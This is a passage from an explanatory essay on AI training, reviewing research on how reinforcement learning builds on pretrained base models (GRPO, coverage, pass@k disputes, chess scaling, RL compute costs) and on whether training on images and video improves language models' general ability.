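But they don't show that lower loss was responsible. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the Navier–Stokes model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. Either way, the model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI ran thousands of copies of it together. The source of the central idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Mathematics also suits AI systems unusually well, because a proof checker can reject every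 wrong attempt, whereas equally hard problems in business strategy or medicine have no such checker.

The published curves cannot separate the effect of a better base model from the effect of everything OpenAI and Anthropic did to it afterwards. The two effects may not simply add up. Reinforcement learning might get much more out of a base model with a loss of 0.76 than out of one with a loss of 0.90, in which case lower loss would matter a great deal even though neither stage could have produced the proofs alone. OpenAI could find out by giving GPT-4o's base model the same reinforcement learning as GPT-6.2's and testing both on the same problems.

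## How reinforcement learning turns a predictor into a problem-solver

Researchers outside OpenAI can't run new reinforcement learning on GPT-4o's base model, but they can run similar experiments on small models, where they control both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The results depend heavily on how often the base model already produces a good answer.

### Sampling answers and rewarding the right ones

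Much recent reinforcement learning uses checkable tasks, such as solving maths problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and ordinary software gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the process repeats with the adjusted model.

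In GRPO, a widely used method, the size of the adjustment depends on how an answer did compared with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If seven are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.4, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a routine one.

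If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At any point in training, reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen what the model sometimes produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of eight attempts includes a success 57% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, fewer than one group in 1,000 includes a success.

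### Coverage

A base model is thus a good starting point if it gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a measurement and ask how it relates to prediction loss. As before, let P be the true distribution of the text and Q the model's. For a number N, they define

Cov_N = the probability that P(answer) / Q(answer) ≥ N, for an answer drawn from P.

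The coverage profile is the value of Cov_N at every N. Despite its name, it measures the share of answers that the model fails to cover, so lower is better. If an answer has a probability of 10% in the data and the model gives it 0.01%, the ratio is 1,000, so the model fails to cover it at N = 1,000 but covers it at N = 10,000.

N is roughly the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that if P is a source of good answers, Cov_N determines, up to constant factors, how far the best of about N attempts falls short of that source. They have no equally exact result for reinforcement learning, but they cite evidence that a model's success over many attempts strongly predicts how well it will do after that training.

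Prediction loss puts a limit on Cov_N:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

The KL divergence is the gap between a model's loss and the entropy floor, measured in nats and summed over a whole answer rather than averaged per token. Each uncovered answer has an extra loss of at least ln N, so if the average extra loss is small, only a few answers can be uncovered. Dividing N by e corrects for answers that are more probable under the model than in the data.

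With a divergence of 2 nats, the bound is about 0.34 at 1,000 samples, so the model may fail to cover a third of the answers. At a million samples, the bound is still 0.16. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1.3 billion samples.

Long answers make this much worse. Suppose a model is only 0.01 nats per token above the floor and an answer has 1,000 tokens. The divergence is then 10 nats, and the bound at 1,000 samples is 1.7. Since no share can exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out. If it described what really happens, reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning would hardly ever succeed.

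Chen and colleagues found that next-token training improves coverage much faster than the bound suggests. If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" once in 10,000 times, a model's 1,000 training examples will probably all be "no", and the best fit to them gives "yes" a probability of zero. The model's divergence is then infinite because it rules out an answer that can occur, but it still covers 99.99% of answers.

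Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that fit their training text as well as possible. The uncovered share falls as the amount of text grows and does not depend directly on the length of the answers. Each uncovered answer in the training text adds at least ln N to the loss, so a model that failed to cover many of them could not be the best fit. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution exactly. They also analysed the step-by-step training that developers use, on a simplified model. There, the uncovered share did depend on the length of the answers, but rescaling the updates removed this dependence.

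### How loss can improve while coverage gets worse

A model can have lower loss than another but worse coverage, because loss depends on the average extra surprisal, while coverage depends on how many answers have a very large one. Suppose one model has an extra surprisal of 3 nats on every answer. It gives each answer about a twentieth of its true probability, so it covers all of them at N = 1,000. A second model has no extra surprisal on 80% of answers and 10 nats on the other 20%. Its average is 2 nats, so its loss is lower, but it gives that 20% about 1/22,000 of their true probability, and even 1,000 attempts will rarely find them.

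Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models to solve problems on graphs. The divergence kept falling throughout training, but coverage improved and then got worse. When the models had many attempts at a problem, coverage predicted success better than divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one to sample from. Better prediction thus made the models a worse starting point for problem-solving, as in some of the fine-tuning experiments. Nobody has shown this in a frontier model. Nobody can measure coverage directly on real text either, because the true distribution is unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose choosing between checkpoints by a kind of tournament instead of by loss.

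The theory also assumes that the training text contains good answers with reasonable probability. It explains how a model can learn abilities from its data, but not how reinforcement learning could take the model beyond those abilities.

### The base model's thousandth attempt

Whether reinforcement learning turns a predictor into a problem-solver became a major dispute in 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solved at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. A large k can reveal abilities that a model seldom shows. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

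On a single attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on maths benchmarks, and the pattern was similar for code and for maths problems with images. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

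With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues took the hardest school maths problems that the base model had solved and read the reasoning behind its right answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, they found at least one valid solution. Code is harder to get right by luck, because a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. They concluded that reinforcement learning made models find solutions more reliably but did not teach new reasoning, and that it narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

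Training a model on reasoning written by a stronger model raised success at every k. Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that new patterns of reasoning have to come from outside. But they suggested that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might let reinforcement learning produce new patterns too.

Some later evidence agrees with them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, and it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these abilities were not rare before reinforcement learning. In a separate run, though, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when reinforcement learning continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and this looks like a real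 improvement in reasoning.

### A few decisions in each answer

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, a sampling method that does the same should improve accuracy as much. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, a hard maths competition for American high school students. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampling method did no better than always choosing the base model's most probable next token, though it helped on easier problems.

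In a further experiment, the base model wrote each answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at only about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, alone produced 35% of the gain.

The 4% figure understates the change, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. But the base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was steered in the right direction. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. So reinforcement learning had improved the model's decisions but also made its answers less varied,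 and that loss of variety was partly avoidable.

### When reinforcement learning goes further

Each round of training changes the model that makes the next round of attempts, so something the base model almost never does can become common in stages. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, so training on that problem alone would be hopeless. But if training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities this way, by improving steps the model can already sometimes do.

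The dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a base model is partly about words. A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some probability, so with enough attempts a tester could get almost any solution from any base model. Yue and colleagues accept this and consider only realistic numbers of attempts. If a base model needs ten billion attempts to solve a problem and only three after reinforcement learning, it seems fair to say that the training added an ability.

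In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a case where the difference was large. They trained a model from scratch on an artificial language with rules for replacing one string of letters with another. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter in at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that had never appeared in its training data.

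The base model solved 17.5% of 80 problems, and none of the 32 hardest, when given 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused the same combinations on new problems. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so it didn't directly indicate which combinations were valid.

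Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to predict its own successful answers, which is ordinary next-token training on good examples. This worked faster at first but soon stopped helping. A successful answer can contain a harmless invalid step, and next-token training copies it. GRPO also uses failed answers, and it makes an invalid step less likely if the step is more common in them than in successful ones. The main result also held for a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logical circuits, so it is not limited to the artificial language.

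Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found a similar contrast in language models that had already learned to apply individual functions to strings of text. Reinforcement learning taught the models to apply one function to the result of another, in combinations they had not seen, and the skill extended to longer chains and to a different task. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

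In other experiments, reinforcement learning has been less successful at teaching models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual maths skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer ones only if it had already trained on some two-part examples, and that a model trained only on the separate skills did not improve. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on the number puzzle Countdown learned to handle more numbers and new forms of calculation, but still had difficulty with certain deeply nested forms.

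### The edge of competence

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the best explanation for these conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (not the Yang Yue who led the study that began the dispute) pretrained small models on artificial maths problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths.

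On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the model's success rate on a single attempt but not its chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, as Yang Yue's team had found. When the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, success within 128 attempts rose by up to 42%, including on longer problems. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. Reinforcement learning therefore helped most when the training problems were at the model's "edge of competence", where it fails often but not always.

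Pretraining also determined whether a skill carried over to problems with a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. If the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could not extend the skill to it. If it made up 1%, even just as very simple problems, the skill carried over well.

On this account, earlier studies that found no new abilities had mostly tested models on familiar kinds of maths and code, where reinforcement learning had little left to add. Studies that did find new abilities used unfamiliar tasks of suitable difficulty. The account may also explain why only some models learned to combine skills, since training has nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a correct combination by chance. The account is based on models with only 100 million parameters, so figures such as 1% probably won't apply to large ones. But the general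 point follows from how reinforcement learning works. A better base model has a wider edge of competence, so reinforcement learning can improve it on more tasks.

### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining

If so, a base model with lower loss should perform better after the same reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could train many models with little compute and check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They used 11 pretraining budgets, the largest a thousand times the smallest.

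Next they trained the models on examples of reasoning, in which a model writes out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train four of the model sizes on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in the solution. In all, they tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Models with lower pretraining loss did better on moderately hard puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and success was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with a lot. (A value of −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always did better.) Loss predicted success less well before reinforcement learning, which suggests that pretraining had given the models abilities they did not yet show.

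Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a formula:

success = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute for reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The first term is a model's success when C equals C₀, and it rises as loss falls. The function g is the extra success from each tenfold increase in C, and it grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens. More pretraining therefore gave a model a better starting point and made further reinforcement learning more productive.

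The formula applies only while a model still has room to improve on the puzzles. All the pretraining text came from the same source, and the puzzles were about the same game, so the experiment could not show whether lowering the loss with different data would help as much. But Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters. They saved copies of it at 14 points while it trained on mostly mathematical text, then trained those copies to solve maths problems.

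The chess results also show why both sides of the dispute could find support. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The success rate on a single attempt rose steadily, while the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts barely changed in the larger models and sometimes fell. Using the compute for pretraining instead often improved the 16-attempt rate more.

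These results make it more likely that the fall in loss at OpenAI in 2026 mattered, even if much of the visible improvement came from reinforcement learning. They also suggest that the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning aren't simply additive.

### The cost of more reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Toby Ord argued that developers could not keep relying on reinforcement learning, because its returns were poor and its cost, so far almost nothing, would rise. In charts OpenAI had published for o1, letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's results for o3 fitted the same pattern.

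Ord then made a rough comparison with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. According to earlier estimates, matching the improvement from one model to the next by reasoning for longer would take about 1,000 times as much computation per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, the same improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

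Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were practical only while it used little compute. Suppose a model's reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Three tenfold increases would raise the total training compute from 1.01 times the pretraining compute to 1.1, then 2, then 11 times. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025.

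Reinforcement learning is inefficient because a model may write thousands of tokens on a checkable task to receive a single reward of 0 or 1, whereas in pretraining it learns something from every token. Ord thinks most of the benefit came from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which takes extra compute for every answer.

The direction of this argument is convincing, but the figure of a million is very uncertain because Ord had to read the slopes from charts without numbers on the compute axis, and most of the data came from one maths competition. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as longer reasoning, instead of twice as many, the million would become about 30,000. The exchange rate isn't fixed either, since the chess models gained more from each tenfold increase when they had trained on more games. As total compute grew, the best share for those models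 to spend on reinforcement learning also grew, but it reached only about 30% at most in the main estimates.

Ord expected slower progress partly because pretraining had stalled. It had stalled at OpenAI, but loss started to fall quickly again a few months later, and scores on the capabilities index kept rising at about the same rate. He may have been right that reinforcement learning was running out of easy gains and still have underestimated progress, because gains from better pretraining replaced them.

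### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell a good answer from a bad one, even when it takes little compute. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis forecast that the gains from reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". The essay predicted that models would become reliable tools for particular tasks but fail outside them. Using AI systems as judges might help, but only by a fixed amount.

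Developers can push reinforcement learning much further in mathematics than in business strategy, because a proof checker can verify mathematical answers. Without a proof checker or its equivalent, developers have to use a reward model or another AI system as the judge, and Gao and colleagues found that optimising too hard against such a judge eventually makes the answers worse.

The famous proofs of 2026 count against the essay's doubts about mathematics. Ruthenis also saw little sign that agents could handle complex software, but agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, mathematics and programming are the main examples of domains where answers are easy to check, so success there does not contradict the claim about other domains.

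The proofs offer some indirect evidence against it. A checker can confirm a finished proof, but it can't identify which unfinished approach is worth another day's work. An AI system that solves a problem after a long search may therefore have learned some judgement that no checker could have rewarded directly, or it may have tried so many approaches that it needed little judgement. Ruthenis also doubted that faster proofs would bring major new ideas, even in mathematics, because nobody can easily verify which ideas are worth having. The famous problems of 2026 don't resolve this, because people had already chosen the questions.

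Experiments on transfer are encouraging but limited. Yuan and colleagues' models applied a skill from one task to another, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models applied a skill in new settings after slight exposure to them in pretraining. But a checker could grade all of those tasks, so the experiments don't show that practice at proofs makes a model better at strategy.

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". This fits Ruthenis's forecast better than the mathematical results do. But they also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the gap can widen while open-ended ability improves. If scores on verifiable tasks rose from 40% to 90% while scores on open-ended tasks rose from 40% to 60%,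 the gap would grow from zero to 30 points. Open-ended ability is also harder to measure, for the same reason it is harder to reward, so some progress may go unnoticed.

Pretraining doesn't require a way to check a model's answers, so if lower loss brings general ability, the fall in loss since early 2026 should have improved models at open-ended work such as strategy and essays, as well as at proofs and code. The gap between open-ended and checkable work could still have grown, because reinforcement learning adds more ability where answers can be checked. But if models have hardly improved at open-ended work since then, either lower loss is adding little general ability or most of the fall came from better prediction of code.

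## Whether training on images and video improved general ability

The argument for a widening gap also cites a precedent. Researchers expected that adding images, video and actions to the training data would ground language models in the physical world and make them more general, but critics say that at scale it did not. If the critics are right, developers have already lowered the loss on an enormous amount of data without gaining much general ability, and the same could happen with text. The disagreement is about whether training on images helps a model solve problems that contain no images, since everyone agrees that it makes a model better with images.

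### Why researchers expected a gain

Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind built a model named Gato. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), they hypothesised that a network would become generally capable if developers kept broadening its training data, and that it would then need little extra data to learn a new task. They hoped the network could use language as common ground to combine what it had learned from very different tasks. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI systems that act in physical or simulated surroundings, describes the same promise that knowledge should transfer between tasks and between modalities (kinds of data such as text, images and sound).

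After Gato, some researchers still hoped that training on images and video would improve general ability. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a team from Meta and New York University argues that text leaves out much of the world's physics, geometry and causality. The team adds that good text is running out, while the supply of video is practically endless.

### Gato's 604 tasks

Gato was a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning photographs, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Reed and colleagues turned all the data into tokens and trained the network to predict the text and actions. It took images as input but was not trained to predict them. On over 450 tasks, it scored more than halfway from random behavior to the level of the expert that supplied its examples.

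"A Generalist Agent" measured transfer by withholding four tasks, pretraining smaller versions of Gato on different selections of data, and then fine-tuning them on a limited number of demonstrations of each withheld task.

| New task | After pretraining on text and images only | After pretraining on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | No benefit | Best result |
| Assembly by a simulated robot | Worse than no pretraining | Best result |
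| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Some benefit | No better than pretraining on similar 3D worlds |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

Training on text and images helped only with the apple task, perhaps because its simulated world looks fairly natural. The boxing game doesn't look like anything else in the training data.

After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded at this new task 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato had already trained on thousands of recordings of robot arms stacking red blocks on blue ones, so we can't attribute the improvement to its training on text or photographs.

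Gato, which trained on many kinds of task, was also worse at Atari than a network of the same size that trained only on Atari. The Atari-only network beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato matched or beat the average human at 23. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they thought a larger version would do better. The *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* judged that Gato did not fully benefit from learning everything in one network, but expected more transfer between tasks in future.

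However, Gato is weak evidence about reasoning in text. Ordinary text made up only about 7% of its training. Reed and colleagues hand-picked their examples of its conversation and noted that its replies were often superficial or wrong.

### From competition to mutual benefit

Eight months later, researchers at Meta measured what different modalities cost each other. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with text, code, images, speech, molecules and some combinations of these. For a model trained on equal amounts of two modalities, they fitted

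loss = average loss of two separate models − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. C is the most that sharing information between the two modalities can lower their average loss. The last two terms are the amount that competition between them adds to the loss, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. Suppose C is 0.10 nats. If competition adds 0.25 nats in a small model, training on both modalities raises the average loss by 0.15. If it adds 0.06 in a large one, the modalities help each other on average, and the loss falls by 0.04.

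For speech and text, the formula predicted that the crossover needing the least compute would come at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on slightly more data, and it did cross over. This successful prediction is evidence against the idea that scale makes modalities less useful to each other. But they measured perplexity, not reasoning, and speech has far more in common with text than photographs do, since it consists of words. They did not train a model large enough to test the crossover for images.

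Their results also suggest that models need much more data to learn images than to learn text. By their fitted exponents, halving the excess loss due to limited data takes about 9 times as much data for code, 23 times for text and 200 times for images.

### Two disappointments in image recognition

In *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale*, Weers, Shankar and colleagues at Apple found a benefit that disappeared with more training data. They started with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with their captions, and added a second task, filling in hidden parts of the pictures and captions. With 11.3 million pairs of pictures and captions, the extra task raised accuracy at recognising objects from 33.1% to 35.2%. With 1.4 billion pairs, it lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 60.9%. It made little difference on most other tests at the larger scale,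 though it still helped with questions about the positions of simple shapes.

Weers and colleagues suspect that the network used capacity to predict patches of the picture that have little to do with its meaning, much as a language model might use capacity to predict surnames. They thought a larger network might not have this problem. Their experiment added a prediction task to a model that already used pictures and text, and all the tests were visual. It is therefore an example of an extra prediction task losing its value, but it doesn't show that training on images fails to improve reasoning.

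In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined 34 models that recognise or generate images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as species of bird, appeared in the training data and compared the counts with how well the models handled each concept. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples. For instance, if going from 100 pictures of a bird to 1,000 adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points take another 9,000 pictures. The pattern remained after they removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests.

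The result gives good reason to doubt that these models generalise well to things they have rarely seen. It is a weaker reason to think that multimodal training fails where text training succeeds, because progress in language models has also depended on multiplying data and compute. Udandarao and colleagues also did not test whether training on images improved performance on tasks that don't involve images.

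### The same text with and without visual data

A more direct test is to keep the amount of text the same and add visual data. In March 2026, *Beyond Language Modeling* compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture. The models had 2.3 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion of them for each token. They learned to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from images.

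Adding video slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text. Adding captioned images made it worse, which the researchers attribute to the captions not reading like ordinary web pages. On a collection of internal notes, which resembled the training text less, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

The direction of the effect also varied between model designs. In a separate series of experiments, the largest ordinary model reached a perplexity of 13.3 with visual data and 13.6 without it, while a mixture-of-experts model reached 12.3 with it and 12.0 without. Both differences are only about 0.02 nats per token.

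The researchers measured text ability only by perplexity, which is a serious limitation. In the earlier example, hard reasoning was worth about 0.005 bits per token, so differences of 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) could easily hide a gain or a loss in reasoning. The experiment shows that visual data hardly changes how well a model predicts text, but we can't infer that it leaves problem-solving unchanged.

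Visual data did help with other visual tasks. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of other data answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone, whether the other data was video, captioned images or plain text. Similarly, a model predicted the view from a moving robot better when general video replaced half of its navigation data.

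### Transfer from text to images, but little in return

In August 2026, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), another study from Meta, examined language, image understanding and image generation separately. The researchers kept 50 billion tokens of one kind of data fixed and added up to 200 billion tokens of another. They measured language ability by perplexity and on 11 benchmarks.

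| Data added | Language | Understanding images | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better | Better |
| Images for the model to describe | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Images for the model to generate | Little change | Little change | – |

Adding text improved results on every group of visual tests, including charts and scientific diagrams, but adding images did not improve language performance. Both additions lengthened training equally, up to fivefold, so longer training alone can't explain this difference.

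One explanation is that the visual tests contain text. *Beyond Language Modeling* suggests this for image generation, where a model that understands the request better will draw a more suitable picture. But training on extra text also lowered the loss on generating images without a written request, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The language tests measured more than perplexity, but they covered a narrow range of abilities. Nine were multiple-choice or similar tests of common sense, reading and school science, and two were tests of factual knowledge. None tested advanced mathematics or programming, where recent models have improved most, so an effect of visual training on long chains of reasoning could have gone unnoticed.

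Visual data also takes up compute that developers could spend on text. In runs with a fixed total of a trillion tokens, increasing the share of text from 10% to 90% raised the average language score from 41.9% to 48.1%. Training on images would therefore reduce a model's language ability somewhat if its developer still had plenty of good text to use instead, but much less if that text had run out.

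### Solid colours and repeated letters

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared the text perplexity of models trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images of various kinds with that of a model trained on the text alone. If images improve language by teaching a model about the physical world, realistic images should help most, but the paper found the opposite.

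| Images | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.21 |
| Random noise | −0.18 |
| Video | +0.05 |
| Natural photographs | +0.08 |

A plain blue square contains no information about physics, so grounding can't explain why the model's predictions improved. The researchers conclude that simple tasks help a second modality, while complex tasks compete with it for capacity. They don't explain in detail why a solid colour would help.

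This experiment also weakens the case that text is special. When the researchers reversed it and varied the text instead, words made of one repeated letter, such as "aaaa", improved image generation the most, even more than real web text did. Some of the transfer from text to images may therefore not depend on the text's meaning. The gains on questions about charts and science are harder to dismiss this way, but the researchers did not repeat those tests with the repeated letters.

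Competition also depended on the network's design. When trained on solid colours and repeated letters, a network that used the same parameters for both modalities did 0.27 points of perplexity worse on text than a text-only model. Giving each modality its own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced the gain of 0.21 instead. Separating all the parameters removed both the harm and the benefit. Weak transfer in older models may therefore be due to their architecture as well as to the images.

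### Adding vision late

Many developers first train a language model and add vision afterwards, so a defender of multimodal training could argue that most models are not a fair test of it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* supports part of this defence. When the training total was a trillion tokens, the later images were introduced, the worse the models became at nearly all visual tasks. Models trained longer on text alone also paid less attention to the image when answering questions about it, and relied more on what the text made likely.

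The researchers repeated the comparison with 13.5-billion-parameter models trained on two trillion tokens. A model trained on images from the start scored 52.9% on the language tests, while one that started training on them 60% of the way through scored 51.8%. Starting early may be better for language than starting late, but the difference is small, about one point, and the researchers used a single random seed. They did not train a text-only model of this size, so the result doesn't show whether training on images improved language ability.

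Pairing the modalities in the training data may also matter. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add the digit in a picture to the digit in a recording and give the last digit of the sum, which is impossible from either alone. Unpaired pictures and recordings never helped with this task, however many the researchers added. Paired ones helped only when there were more than about 2,900 different pairs and the network saw more than about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. A network that made ten passes through the data would therefore need about 4,000 different pairs to make any progress.

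A developer who stopped at 3,000 pairs would wrongly conclude that combining the two modalities was useless. Developers of much larger models could make the same mistake, but the analogy is only partial, because the digits test whether a network can combine a picture with a sound when it has both, while the precedent concerns problems where the model has only text.

### The argument for a physical world model

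In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that neither text prediction nor the usual multimodal approach will reach general intelligence. He thinks general intelligence has to include the ability to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Two people can play Othello with pen and paper because the game consists of symbols, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. Spiegel concludes that such tasks need a model of the physical world that captures more than people can put into words.

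He doubts that next-token training will produce one, because a shortcut is usually easier to learn. For example, people know a fridge can't be inside an apple because they know how big both are. A language model could instead learn a rule of grammar that allows "the apple is in the fridge" and forbids the reverse. It would need a great many such rules, but it has an enormous amount of text to learn them from.

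Spiegel argues that adding images would not solve this, because developers train separate components for each modality and then join them. The model's knowledge of a concept is then scattered among components with different objectives, and may be inconsistent. He would prefer one system for perceiving text, images and video, and one for producing every kind of action, so that the modalities merge as the model interacts with its surroundings.

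Part of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* supports him. The researchers removed all yellow objects from the pictures that a model learned to draw, but kept them in the pictures that it learned to describe. The model could not then draw yellow objects. In the reverse experiment, learning to draw yellow objects did not teach it to describe them. If the model had one concept of yellow, learning it through one task should have been enough for the other. Knowledge of spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects did carry over somewhat from describing to drawing. Learning to draw a colour or shape also helped the model learn to answer questions about it faster later, so some transfer had occurred but did not show until further training.

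*Beyond Language Modeling* is less favourable to Spiegel's view. A network left to select which of its components to use used largely the same ones for describing images as for generating them, though nobody had designed it to share them. The model that learned to navigate could also predict how the view would change after an instruction in ordinary English, such as "get out of the shadow!", although its navigation data gave actions as numbers. These results are signs of a useful model of space, but they fall far short of showing that a model could repair a car.

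A more basic reply is that Spiegel's definition requires more than many kinds of problem-solving do. A system that can't untie a knot may still prove theorems, write software and plan a business, and AI systems have already done the first two very well. His argument gives a good reason to expect a gap between text prediction and physical skill, but a much weaker reason to expect one between text prediction and problems that people solve with symbols.

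### How far the precedent reaches

The experiments support a weak version of the precedent. A network can get much better at predicting images and video while its scores on text hardly change, so better prediction doesn't necessarily make a model better at everything. Anyone who expects lower loss to bring general ability needs a reason to think the skills that lower the loss are useful for other tasks.

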